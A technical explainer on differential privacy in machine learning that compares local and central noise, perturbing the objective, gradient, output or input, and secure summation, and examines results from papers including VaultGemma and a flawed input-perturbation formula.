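When people noise their own records, the problem arises even if the analyst picks the same fields for everyone. In the updated version of the paper, Dwork and colleagues show that this case requires at least on the order of 2^(d/3) / ε^(2/3) records, where d is the number of fields. For 90 fields and ε = 0.5, that is more than a billion records, ignoring constants.

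The proof starts with the records that would give an odd count, which are half of all possible records. Differential privacy keeps the probability of any report within a narrow range, whichever record produced it. For most choices of fields, averaging that probability over the odd half gives nearly the same result as averaging it over all possible records. Odd and even records therefore produce each report with almost the same average probability.

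A trusted holder does not need exponentially many records when the question is the same for everyone. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2008 method by Avrim Blum, Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth. From one release, it can give approximate answers to exponentially many counting questions, and the number of records it needs grows only as a power of d. The method can require an enormous amount of computation, but it shows that the need for exponentially many records comes from noising them one at a time.

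Suppose people answer 20 yes-or-no questions by randomized response, so that each reported answer is true with probability 0.75, and an analyst wants to estimate the share of people with an odd number of yes answers. Each answer included in the calculation halves the signal, so about one millionth of it is left after 20. Detecting it would take about a trillion people, even though the total ε is 22, which is hardly any protection. If the analyst had chosen this question before collecting the data, each phone could have computed whether its owner's count was odd and randomized only that result. Ten thousand people would then be enough to estimate the share to within about one percentage point, with an ε of 1.1.

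### Patterns that a model cannot learn from one round

Similar limits apply to training. Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) showed in *What Can We Learn Privately?* that a local method can learn a pattern without an exponential number of records exactly when an algorithm can learn it from statistical queries. Such an algorithm receives only approximate averages over the examples, such as the share of patients who are over 60 and were readmitted.

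A local method can answer any statistical query, meaning the average of a function over the population, by asking a new group of people to evaluate the function on their own records, add Laplace noise and send in the result. An answer accurate to within τ takes on the order of 1/(ε²τ²) people. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed the reverse, that an algorithm with access only to averages can generate realistic private reports, even though local methods can be much more complicated than a list of averages. The algorithm draws a report as if from an arbitrary record, then uses a statistical query to decide whether to keep it. This works because under differential privacy, no report is much more or less likely to come from an arbitrary record than from a real one.

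Most known learning methods that tolerate noisy data can work with statistical queries. Parity is the standard exception. Suppose a label depends on whether a patient has an odd number of "yes" answers among certain fields, and the model has to find those fields. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* notes that an algorithm can learn this efficiently from clean data but not from statistical queries. Each clean record provides an equation about the hidden set of fields, and roughly d equations are enough to solve for it. Averages are almost useless because the labels from two different sets of fields agree exactly half of the time, so testing a wrong set only rules out that set.

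Kasiviswanathan and colleagues designed a differentially private method that lets a trusted holder learn parity to a fixed accuracy from a number of records proportional to d/ε. In the local model, learning parity requires a number of records exponential in d, regardless of how many rounds of interaction are allowed.

They also constructed a task that is easy in two rounds but not in one. In half of the records, the label reveals whether one particular field belongs to the hidden set. In the other half, the label is the odd-or-even result, which may have been reversed for everyone. With two rounds, the collector can first find the hidden set and then use it to learn whether those labels are reversed. With only one round, it must prepare every question before it knows the set, and the number of records it needs becomes exponential. A one-round method can still easily reach 75% accuracy, so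 the difficulty is in getting the remaining quarter right.

Adding rounds can keep reducing the number of people needed. *Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that for any number of rounds k, some task needs exponentially more people with k rounds than with k + 1.

These tasks are artificial, and for years it was unclear whether ordinary models had the same problem. Adam Smith, Abhradeep Thakurta and Jalaj Upadhyay studied logistic regression and other models with convex objectives in *Is Interaction Necessary for Distributed Private Learning?* (2017). The best local methods at the time needed as many rounds as there were people. The three researchers found methods that needed far fewer, including some that needed only one. But their general one-round method needed exponentially more records as the number of model parameters grew, and they proved that an important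 class of one-round methods could not avoid this.

Amit Daniely and Vitaly Feldman proved in *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* (2019) that any one-round method that learns linear classifiers for every possible distribution of the data needs exponentially many records, while a method with several rounds needs only a polynomial number. Linear classifiers add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold.

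Their result left open the easier case in which a wide gap separates the two classes. Yuval Dagan and Feldman showed in *Interaction is Necessary for Distributed Learning with Privacy or Communication Constraints* (2020) that even this case can require exponentially many records. They constructed pairs of populations whose averages, variances and many higher-order statistics almost match, although a flat boundary separates nearly all of one population from the other. A collector who must choose every question in advance is unlikely to find that boundary. The result also rules out a general, efficient one-round method for training linear models with convex objectives.

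All three papers concern worst cases, and a real medical dataset may be much easier than the ones in the proofs. Still, the results mean nobody can promise in advance that a reasonable number of noisy records will be enough to train such a model. A team would have to test this on its own data.

### Tasks that work in one round

Averages, histograms and linear regression avoid the exponential increase in records because the collector knows from the start which quantities it needs. For linear regression, these are the averages of the products of each pair of features, and of each feature with the outcome. They do not depend on the slopes, so the collector can estimate them all at once and then solve for the slopes. In logistic regression, the gradient depends on the features and the current parameters together, and no short list of averages can replace it. Duchi and colleagues note that noising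 the features works in special cases such as linear regression, but that most related models have no efficient standard method. They recommend updating the model one person at a time instead.

Even for linear regression, estimating these averages from noisy copies of the records takes many records. The earlier feature lies between −1 and 1 and has a variance of 1/3, while its Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a variance of 8. The team can subtract the noise variance, but it still needs about 300,000 records to estimate the feature's variance to within 10%, and the outcome has no protection.

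Suppose each phone instead computes the square of its owner's value and the product of that value and the outcome (also between −1 and 1), then sends both results with Laplace noise, using half of ε for each. This protects the outcome too. If the covariance is as large as the variance, about 29,000 people are enough to estimate both to within 10%. But the team could use those reports for little besides this regression.

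## Adding noise to the objective, the gradient or the finished model instead

If people trust the training team with their raw records, the team can add the noise itself. As with averages, this takes far less noise than adding it to each record, because the noise has to hide only one record's influence on the combined result, and that influence shrinks as the dataset grows.

For the records with 14 features clipped to length 1, input perturbation with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^−5 adds a noise vector of length about 53 to every record. Averaging 10,000 noisy records reduces the noise to a length of about 0.53. A trusted team training a logistic regression on the same 10,000 people can instead draw one random vector of length about 57 and add it to the sum of their gradients, which leaves noise of length about 0.0057 in the average gradient.

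### Objective perturbation

Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, start from ordinary training with a ridge penalty. The team looks for the parameters f that minimize

J(f) = (1/n) × (sum of the losses on n records) + (Λ/2) × ‖f‖²,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a record's label and Λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every record has a length of at most 1, and every label is −1 or +1.

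To make the result private, the team draws a random vector b, adds the term (1/n) × b·f to the objective, and minimizes the new function. It publishes the parameters and keeps b secret. The extra term tilts the bowl-shaped objective in a random direction, which moves its lowest point. The density of b is proportional to e^(−ε′‖b‖/2), so all directions are equally likely and, with d features, the average length of b is 2d/ε′.

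The value ε′ is slightly smaller than ε:

ε′ = ε − 2 ln(1 + c/(nΛ)).

Here c is the largest curvature of the loss, which is 1/4 for logistic regression. With 10,000 records, Λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, ε′ is 0.495. If the dataset is so small that ε′ would be zero or negative, the algorithm strengthens the penalty and sets ε′ to ε/2.

The privacy proof works backwards from the published model. The gradient is zero at the objective's minimum, so b must exactly cancel the gradients of the losses and the penalty. For a given dataset, each model therefore corresponds to exactly one value of b. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the dataset contained one patient's record or another's. The two possibilities require values of b that differ only by the difference between the two records' gradients. Each record's gradient has a length of at most 1, so the lengths of the two values of b differ by at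 most 2. The density of b falls by a factor of e^(ε′/2) per unit of length, so one value is at most e^ε′ times as likely as the other.

The algorithm uses ε′ instead of ε to allow for a smaller effect. Replacing a record also slightly changes the curvature of the objective, which changes how close together the models produced by nearby values of b are. This can change a model's probability density by a factor of at most (1 + c/(nΛ))², so the algorithm subtracts the logarithm of that factor from ε in advance to get ε′.

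The proof requires an objective with a single valley. If there were several, some models might not be the lowest point for any b. A model could then be possible with one patient's record and impossible with another's, which no finite ε allows. The loss must also be smooth. If it has a sharp corner, a range of values of b can lead to the same model, exactly on the corner, and the corner's position depends on someone's record. This excludes the usual loss for support vector machines, a common type of classifier, so Chaudhuri and colleagues use the Huber loss, which rounds the corner off. Finally, the published model has to be the exact minimum, because the proof calculates b from the gradient being zero there, but real optimization software stops when it is close enough.

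### The Gaussian version and its repairs

In 2012 Daniel Kifer, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta analysed objective perturbation with Gaussian noise. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, restate their result for an objective that adds up the losses instead of averaging them. The penalty is (λ/2) × ‖f‖², and each coordinate of b has standard deviation σ. The method is (ε, δ)-DP if

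λ ≥ 2β/ε and σ ≥ L × √(8 ln(2/δ) + 4ε) / ε,

where L is the length of the longest possible gradient of one record and β is the largest curvature. For logistic regression with ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, this gives a σ of about 10 and a λ of at least 0.5. The length of the noise now grows with the square root of the number of features, while in the original version it grows in proportion to that number.

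The proof contained an error that went unnoticed for about a decade. It wrongly treats the difference between the values of b that two neighbouring datasets require as independent of the noise. That difference is a record's gradient at the published model, and the published model depends on the noise. Redberg and colleagues repaired the proof for generalized linear models, which include linear and logistic regression. In these models a record's gradient points along its feature vector whatever the noise, so only its size can vary.

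For other convex losses, the guarantee gets weaker as the number of parameters, d, grows. One part of the privacy loss is −ln(1 − β/λ) for a generalized linear model, but Redberg and colleagues could only bound it by d times that amount in the general case. If β/λ is 0.1, this part is about 0.105 for a generalized linear model, while the bound for another convex model with 100 parameters is about 10.5.

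They also removed the need to find the exact minimum, building on a 2019 method by Roger Iyengar and colleagues. The team training the model runs any optimizer until the gradient is shorter than a small threshold τ. Because the penalty makes the objective strongly convex, the result is within τ/λ of the true minimum. The team then adds a little Gaussian noise to the parameters to hide the remaining difference. It can try as many optimizers and learning rates as it likes without increasing ε, because the objective already contains the noise and every attempt approximates the same minimum.

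### Output perturbation

Output perturbation adds noise to the finished parameters. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that replacing one record moves the minimum of J by at most 2/(nΛ), which is 0.02 for 10,000 records and Λ = 0.01. The noise has a distribution of the same shape as that of b, and its average length is 0.56 for 14 features and ε = 0.5.

Objective perturbation usually disturbs the parameters less than output noise does. If the 14 features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the model's predictions are close to 50%, the random term moves the parameters by only about 0.2. The losses themselves limit this movement, most strongly in the directions where it would do the most harm to predictions. Output noise is equally large in every direction, and it has to be large enough for the worst possible dataset, in which only the penalty limits how far the parameters move.

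The proof for output perturbation makes weaker assumptions about the loss, which must be convex and have a bounded slope but doesn't need bounded curvature. The proof still requires a strongly convex penalty, so neither method works with the L1 penalty, which analysts use to set unimportant coefficients to zero.

### Gradient perturbation

DP-SGD protects every step of training instead of the final result. It repeats the following steps:

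1. Pick a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
2. Compute the gradient of each record in the batch separately.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is a fixed multiple of C.
5. Move the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite to the noisy sum.

Clipping limits the effect of one record on the sum, however irregular the objective is, so the privacy proof does not need convexity or an exact minimum, and training can stop after any step. But each step uses the raw records again, so the privacy loss accumulates. Random batches reduce this loss because a record outside the batch has no effect on that step, and an attacker does not know which records were in the batch.

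Computing a separate gradient for every record is slow. Capano and colleagues found that a simple implementation of clipping can make training a three-layer network 200 times slower. Adjusting the settings also adds to the privacy loss, because every trial run uses the raw data again.

The standard calculation of ε assumes that an attacker sees the model after every step. The real privacy loss might be much smaller if the team publishes only the final model, but *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits have mostly not found this. Audits have measured a privacy loss close to the calculated ε, in some cases within 30%, under a wide range of assumptions about what the attacker can see, including only the final model. Modi and colleagues designed a filter that drops suspicious records during training without raising the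 calculated ε. Existing audits detected almost no leakage when the filter was used, though a better audit might still find some.

### Error rates side by side

The table gives the approximate number of records needed to bring a classifier's average loss to within α of the best achievable, leaving out constants and logarithms. R is the length of the best classifier's parameter vector, which is larger when the classes are hard to separate. The example uses d = 14, ε = 0.5, α = 0.01, R = 1 and the curvature of logistic regression, c = 1/4.

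| Method | Records needed (the largest of the terms) | Example | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | R²/α² | 10,000 | Convex loss |
| Output perturbation | R²/α², dR/(αε), d√c R²/(α^1.5 ε) | 14,000 | Smooth convex loss, strongly convex penalty |
| Objective perturbation | R²/α², dR/(αε), cR²/(αε) | 10,000 | As above, with bounded curvature and an exact minimum |
| DP-SGD | R²/α², √d R/(αε) | 10,000 | Convex loss (for the accuracy, not the privacy), δ above zero |
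| Best local methods | dR²/(α²ε²) | 560,000 | ε up to 1, several rounds of questions |

The terms for output and objective perturbation come from Chaudhuri and colleagues, and the term for DP-SGD comes from a 2014 analysis by Raef Bassily, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta. In the three central methods, the terms that contain ε grow more slowly than 1/α² as the target accuracy rises. With a large enough dataset, these methods therefore need almost no more records than non-private training, whereas the local model always needs about 56 times as many. That figure is optimistic for input perturbation, because it applies to local methods that update the model as people answer. Adding Gaussian noise to the features of a logistic regression has no such guarantee and also shrinks the coefficients.

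These formulas are a poor guide to which central method works best in practice. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* that gradient perturbation's proven accuracy was no better than the other two methods', and sometimes worse, although it did much better in their experiments.

The methods also differ in computing time. DP-SGD needs a number of gradient calculations proportional to n², where n is the number of records, to reach the best possible error. Redberg and colleagues proved that objective perturbation can reach that error with a number proportional to n log n for generalized linear models with a smooth loss. For 100,000 records, ignoring constants, that is about a million calculations instead of 10 billion.

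### Experiments with a trusted trainer

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested their two methods at ε = 0.1 on two tasks. The first was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using 45,220 records with 105 features from the Adult dataset. The second was to recognize attacks on a computer network, using 70,000 records with 119 features from KDDCup99. The table shows the share of wrong predictions.

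| Dataset and model | No privacy | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 15.3% | 24.0% | 21.6% |
| Adult, support vector machine | 15.2% | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| KDDCup99, logistic regression | 0.16% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| KDDCup99, support vector machine | 0.13% | 0.92% | 0.64% |

On Adult, predicting a low income for everyone is wrong about 25% of the time, so output perturbation learned almost nothing. The results also look slightly better than they should, because the researchers picked the penalty strength with the lowest error for each method and did not count that choice towards ε. They describe a private way to choose, which trains a model for each penalty strength on a separate part of the data and then picks one at random, strongly favouring those with few mistakes. Adult was too small to divide this way.

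They did not test input noise, but its effect on the Adult dataset can be estimated. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−5, Balle and Wang's exact condition requires noise with a standard deviation of about 61 on each of the 105 features. If training starts with all parameters at zero, the average gradient in the first step has a length of at most 0.5. Noise on the records adds an error of length about 1.5 to that gradient, even if the income labels are left unprotected. Objective perturbation adds an error of about 0.05 and also protects the labels. A model trained on the noised records would predict income little better than guessing.

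Studies have differed on whether objective perturbation or DP-SGD is more accurate. These comparisons often leave out the privacy loss from choosing DP-SGD's learning rate. Redberg and colleagues ran DP-SGD both with and without counting this loss, setting δ to 10^−5. The table shows accuracy on Adult and on an artificial dataset, Synthetic-L.

| Dataset and ε | DP-SGD, tuning ignored | DP-SGD, tuning counted | Objective perturbation |
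|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 0.1 | 81.61% | 78.32% | 81.37% |
| Adult, 1 | 83.54% | 82.40% | 83.18% |
| Adult, 8 | 84.19% | 83.66% | 83.99% |
| Synthetic-L, 0.1 | 93.85% | 77.34% | 90.05% |
| Synthetic-L, 1 | 95.25% | 93.15% | 94.50% |
| Synthetic-L, 8 | 95.43% | 95.17% | 95.30% |

When the privacy loss from tuning was counted, objective perturbation was more accurate than DP-SGD in all six cases, with the largest difference at ε = 0.1. Redberg and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat disadvantages DP-SGD, because the best tools for measuring the privacy loss from tuning do not work with the tightest accounting for DP-SGD. They use the add-or-remove definition of neighbouring datasets, so an ε of 0.1 in this table can be as high as 0.2 under the replace-one definition.

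### Experiments that include input noise

Few experiments compare input noise with the other methods directly, and in those described here, the same ε does not give equivalent protection across methods. For *Privacy vs Utility analysis when applying Differential Privacy on Machine Learning Classifiers*, Selvarathnam, Ragel and colleagues (2023) trained four kinds of classifier at values of ε from 0.01 to 1000. They added noise either to the data or at a later stage that depended on the classifier. The classifiers predicted which group of similar users a person belonged to. One dataset contained 100,000 Netflix users' ratings of 1,000 films, and the other contained shoppers' purchases among 599 products.

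At low ε, adding noise at these later stages gave more accurate results than adding it to the records for neural networks, logistic regression and naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as unrelated. With Laplace noise on the Netflix ratings, every classifier lost considerable accuracy at low ε, and logistic regression improved only when ε reached about 1000. The number of features explains much of this. A record of 1,000 ratings from 1 to 5 has an L1 sensitivity of 4,000, so even at ε = 1000, protecting the whole record requires adding Laplace noise of scale 4 to every rating.

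Input noise did better in some conditions. The researchers used naive Bayes to compare types of noise. Gaussian noise on the data became more accurate than Laplace noise at an ε of around 10. At low ε, the best results came from the "staircase" mechanism, a refinement of Laplace noise whose density falls in steps. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, handled noisy data better than the other classifiers.

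Several features of the study make its comparison of the stages hard to interpret:

- The researchers tested the input-noised models on noised records. Some of the lost accuracy would return if users entered true measurements.
- The groups came from clustering users by their behaviour, and the paper describes no noise on these labels. If the labels stayed as they were, they revealed something about the raw records.
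- For neural networks, the researchers added up DP-SGD's privacy losses by plain composition. This overstates ε, so DP-SGD could have done better at the same true ε.
- They describe the private logistic regression as having noise added after training, but the method they used is objective perturbation.

The study extends *Not one but many Tradeoffs* (Zhao, Kaafar and Kourtellis, 2020), which compared adding noise before, during and after training, using the same two datasets and synthetic ones. It recommends choosing a method based on how complex the data is and what balance of privacy and accuracy the user needs.

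*DP-UTIL* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021) compared adding noise to the input data, the objective, the gradient, the finished model and its predictions. It tested logistic regressions and neural networks on image, medical and financial data, and measured privacy by how well a membership inference attack worked. Noise on predictions reduced accuracy the least in every test. The attack was least successful against logistic regressions trained with objective perturbation and neural networks trained with gradient perturbation, so input noise was not the best on either measure. But prediction noise protects only the model's answers, and the privacy loss grows with every query. The attack also cannot measure the main benefit of input noise, which is that the training team never sees the raw records.

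### Large models trained with differential privacy

DP-SGD is the only one of these methods that developers have used to train large neural networks from scratch with a meaningful ε, but the resulting models are still much less accurate than those trained without privacy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Modi and colleagues cite best private results from 2021 and 2022 of 60% accuracy at an ε of about 1 and just over 80% at about 8, compared with more than 99% without privacy. At an ε of 8, one person's record can make an outcome about 3,000 times as likely.

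In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters and was then the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's specialized chips, with batches averaging about 518,000 sequences. The batches had to be so large because the model has so many parameters. The noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping limit. Across a billion parameters, this adds up to a vector about 19,000 times as long as the longest gradient a single sequence could contribute. With 500 sequences in a batch, the noise would be almost 40 times as long as the longest possible sum of their gradients. With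 518,000 sequences, it is less than 4% as long as the longest possible sum, though the actual sum is much shorter because the gradients point in different directions.

The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy. ARC-E consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short text, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

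| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | 51.8% | 39.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 71.3% | 61.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion, released in 2019) | 51.1% | 47.9% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe than VaultGemma, so privacy does not account for the whole gap between them.

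To test for memorization, the developers gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorized text, even allowing for small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had repeated some. However, the formal guarantee covers only sequences, not people or documents. Some documents appeared in the training data as many as seven times, and for those the guarantee weakens to an ε of 14.

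Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private training also makes models less factual. When they asked models to write encyclopedia articles, VaultGemma made more false claims than the ordinary Gemma models. They then fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI and science that were published after GPT-J's original training data was collected. A second language model split each generated article into short claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average share of correct claims.

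| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At ε = 8, fine-tuning produced no measurable improvement on the AI articles. The differences are small, and on these articles the difference between ε = 16 and no privacy was not statistically significant for all measures. But human checkers found the same pattern in a sample of 30 AI topics. In the half of the sample with the higher automatic scores, the source article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the claims made by the private model with ε = 16.

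Differential privacy is supposed to stop a model from learning a fact that appears in only one record. Ramesh and colleagues expected private models to leave such facts out, but the models stated false ones instead. Noise during training spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong ones more likely. A privately trained model learned a new fact only if it appeared several times in the data, and with stricter privacy it did not learn the fact at any frequency they tested. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal these errors, and the private models often scored better on it than the ordinary model while getting more facts wrong.

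### What input noise offers in return

Input perturbation is much less accurate at the same ε, but it is the only one of the four methods that removes the need to trust the training team. It also works with any kind of model. Objective perturbation needs a convex objective and DP-SGD needs gradients, so a team that wants a random forest has to find a private algorithm for random forests, with its own proof and code, either of which can be wrong. Selvarathnam and colleagues avoided an existing private random forest program because the researcher behind the method had published a correction to it, and used a library that included the fix. With noised records, a team can use ordinary, well-tested software for every model.

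The third benefit is unlimited reuse, but adding noise to the results instead also allows a lot of reuse. Suppose a trusted hospital with 10,000 records publishes averages with Gaussian noise and keeps the total ε fixed. The noise on each average has to grow with the square root of the number of averages it plans to publish, so the hospital could publish about 10,000 before each was as noisy as an average of individually noised records. A trusted trainer is therefore the better choice for a handful of models. Noising the records makes more sense when many independent teams will use the data for purposes nobody can list in advance, or when the hospital wants to delete the originals and stop tracking ε.

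## Using less noise per record and protecting only the combined result

Contributors can keep their raw records private and add no more total noise than a trusted trainer would, if they produce the noise together. Suppose 10,000 patients each hold a record with 14 features, clipped to length 1, and a research team wants only the average, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^−5. A trusted trainer would add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 14.1 to each feature of the total. If each patient instead adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.141 to each feature of their own record, the noise in each feature of the total has a standard deviation of 0.141 × √10,000, or 14.1.

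Each patient therefore adds a hundredth of the noise that would protect their record by itself, and the average is as accurate as one released by a trusted holder. Using so little noise is safe only if nobody sees the individual records, because anyone who sees one can read it almost perfectly. The ε of a single noisy record is about 160 by Balle and Wang's exact condition.

### Small noises that add up

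Kazuto Fukuchi, Quang Khai Tran and Jun Sakuma applied this idea to model training in 2017. In their method, each contributor adds Gaussian noise with a variance proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of contributors. The training team then fits a model to the noisy data in the usual way. Together, the contributors' noise forms the random term used in objective perturbation, so the finished model is (ε, δ)-DP.

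The method requires a quadratic loss, such as the squared error in linear regression. For a model with coefficients b, half the squared error on one record is

½(y − b·x)² = ½(b·x)² − b·(yx) + ½y².

The middle term depends on b only through its dot product with the vector yx. If a contributor adds noise u to yx, their loss changes by −b·u. Summed over all contributors, the change is −b·(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ). Objective perturbation adds a term of the same form, with one random vector in place of the sum.

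Objective perturbation also needs a ridge penalty, and noise on the features supplies it. Adding noise with variance σ²/n to each feature of n records raises the total loss by about ½σ²‖b‖². In *DP-UTIL*'s formula for the method, σ² is close to 2β/ε for large datasets, where β is the largest curvature of the loss. That matches the minimum penalty in the Gaussian version of objective perturbation. Small datasets need a little more noise because the sum of a few squared random numbers can easily fall below its expected value.

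With other losses, the noise added to individual records does not combine into a single random term that is independent of the data. In logistic regression, for example, noise on a feature passes through a nonlinear function, so its effect depends on the record and the current coefficients. *DP-UTIL* nevertheless used the method for logistic regression, where the method's privacy proof does not apply.

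Fukuchi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the model's excess loss falls in proportion to 1/n, as it does for the best central methods. They tested the method on census data, using training sets of 128 to 2,097,152 records, ε values of 0.1 and 1, and 100 trials. The noise on each record shrinks by a factor of 128 between the smallest and largest of those training sets, so each record has less protection as more people take part.

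### Why the noisy records are not safe to share

The guarantee holds for the combined result because the noise from all the records adds up. The post-processing theorem can't establish it, since that would require the noisy records to be private at the stated ε. The guarantee doesn't cover a training team that receives the records one by one, because that team sees far more than the combined result.

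The paper includes a formula for the protection that remains against such a team. For 2,097,152 records, a target of ε = 1 with δ = 0.01 for the model, and a loss whose slope and curvature are both at most 1, the formula gives a local ε of about 7,600, though it is not valid at values that large. The noise on each feature has a standard deviation of only about 0.001, so for records of length up to 1, Balle and Wang's lower bound on Gaussian noise puts the true local ε at at least about 2 million. At either value, the records are in effect unprotected.

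The guarantee also fails for results that use only some of the records. In the example with 10,000 patients, suppose the team publishes an average for a ward with 20 of them. The noise in those 20 records adds up to a standard deviation of only 0.63, so the ε of that average is about 18 instead of 0.5. If each record had the full amount of noise, the guarantee would hold for any group of patients the team chose.

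This makes it misleading to compare the method's accuracy with that of ordinary input perturbation at the same ε. In the medical test in *DP-UTIL*, which predicted whether patients had COVID-19, logistic regression at ε = 1 lost almost none of its accuracy with this kind of input noise, compared with 14.5% with objective perturbation and 20.1% with output perturbation. On a loan dataset with several grades to predict, accuracy fell by 54% with input noise and about 37% with objective perturbation. In both tests, ε was the privacy target for the finished model and is a poor measure of how private the noisy records are.

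### A formula with too little noise

In *Input Perturbation* (2020), Kang, Liu and colleagues proposed adding much less noise, with a variance for each record proportional to T/n², where T is the number of training steps. They wrote that the method protects the data, the gradients and the model simultaneously, and that its accuracy is similar to or better than that of some of the best central methods. They also extended it to losses, including some non-convex ones, that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far above its minimum.

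The formula cannot be right if each record receives its own noise, and a simple average is a counterexample. Finding an average is a form of training, because if the loss is half the squared distance between a record and the model's parameters, the average record minimizes the total loss. This loss is strongly convex, and clipping the records limits its slope, so the formula should cover it.

Replacing one clipped record can change the sum of the records by up to 2, regardless of the number of records, n. The variance of the noise in the sum therefore has to stay constant as n grows. Since the variances of independent noise terms add, each record needs noise with variance proportional to 1/n. If the variance per record is proportional to T/n² instead, the variance in the sum is proportional to T/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

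For example, suppose there are a million patients and 100 training steps, with ε = 0.5, δ = 10^−5, and the formula's unspecified constants set to 1. Each feature receives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.00007. This gives the sum noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07, but it needs 14.1 to meet the chosen ε and δ. An attacker who knows everyone else's true record can multiply the published average by a million, subtract the known records, and recover the remaining patient's features to within about 0.07. The true ε is about 560. With larger constants, the formula would still fail, but at a larger n.

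The formula would give enough noise if the number of training steps grew in proportion to the number of records. But the number of steps doesn't affect privacy in this example. With a step size of 1, gradient descent reaches the average of the noisy records in its first step and stays there, so a team publishes the same average whether it runs one step or 1,000.

The error seems to come from the proof's use of a single noise vector, z, for every record. If everyone added the same vector, the noises would sum to n times z instead of partly cancelling, and a variance proportional to 1/n² would be enough to protect the average. But subtracting one noisy record from another would then remove z and leave the exact difference between the two patients' records. Anyone who knew a single true record, including any patient who knew their own, could work out z and recover every other record in the table.

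Even with a shared vector, the proof has gaps. It treats certain quantities as the fixed centres of Gaussian distributions, although those quantities also contain z. It then adds up the privacy losses of the T training steps as if each step had fresh noise, but the contributors draw the noise only once. Reused noise can cancel. Suppose one step reveals x + u and another reveals 2x + u, where x is a private value and u is the noise. Each result hides x by itself, but subtracting the first from the second gives x exactly. The usual composition rules don't cover this case because they assume that each release has its own randomness.

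The preprint's public record lists only the February 2020 version, and there is no sign of a published correction or reply. Later papers have repeated the formula. Nichani and colleagues present it in an appendix, together with Fukuchi's, as a tighter version of the ordinary bound for Gaussian noise on records. But the algorithm in that appendix gives every record independent noise, and the formula fails in that case. The ordinary bound also applies to the records themselves, while the other two formulas apply only to the trained model. Nichani and colleagues' findings on fairness do not depend on the formula, because they vary the amount of noise directly.

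*DP-UTIL* used the formula to train neural networks, so its results for input noise at a given ε are unreliable. It measured leakage with a membership inference attack, as the share of training records correctly flagged as training data minus the share of other records wrongly flagged. With input noise on CIFAR-10, leakage was between 1 and 15 percentage points for ε below 100, and about 38 points above that. With gradient perturbation, it was about 1 point at ε = 1 and only 8 points at ε = 10,000.

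These measurements are consistent with too little noise, though they do not disprove the stated guarantee, since even a true ε of 1 allows leakage of up to 46 points. With 15,000 training images, 6,000 training steps and the other constants set to 1, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.018 at ε = 1, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Protecting a whole image of 3,072 values at that ε takes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 207.

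### Adding up records that nobody can see

Each record needs only a little noise when the collector can see nothing but the total. Secure summation lets the collector compute that total without seeing the individual values. In one common version, every pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts. Each message looks random to the collector, but the masks cancel when it adds up all the messages.

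An exact total is not private, as the example of Rick's salary showed, so each phone adds a small share of the Gaussian noise before it adds the masks. The collector sees only the total, which contains the full amount of noise and is as accurate as the total a trusted holder would release.

*Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) describes an early system of this kind, in which the participants jointly do the work of a trusted database holder. Its protocols are secure against malicious participants. If each participant drew their own share of the noise, a dishonest one could leave theirs out, so the participants generate the noise together. For Gaussian noise, they jointly toss a large number of coins without any of them seeing the results, and the total number of heads is approximately Gaussian.

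Malicious participants can also spoil the result. A phone that should send a value between 0 and 1 could send a million, and the masks would hide this from the collector. Some systems therefore require each phone to prove cryptographically that its value is within the allowed range, without revealing anything else about the value.

Secure summation suits linear regression well, because the regression needs only sums of products of the features with each other and with the outcome. With 14 features there are 119 such products, which each phone can calculate from its owner's record and send in one masked message.

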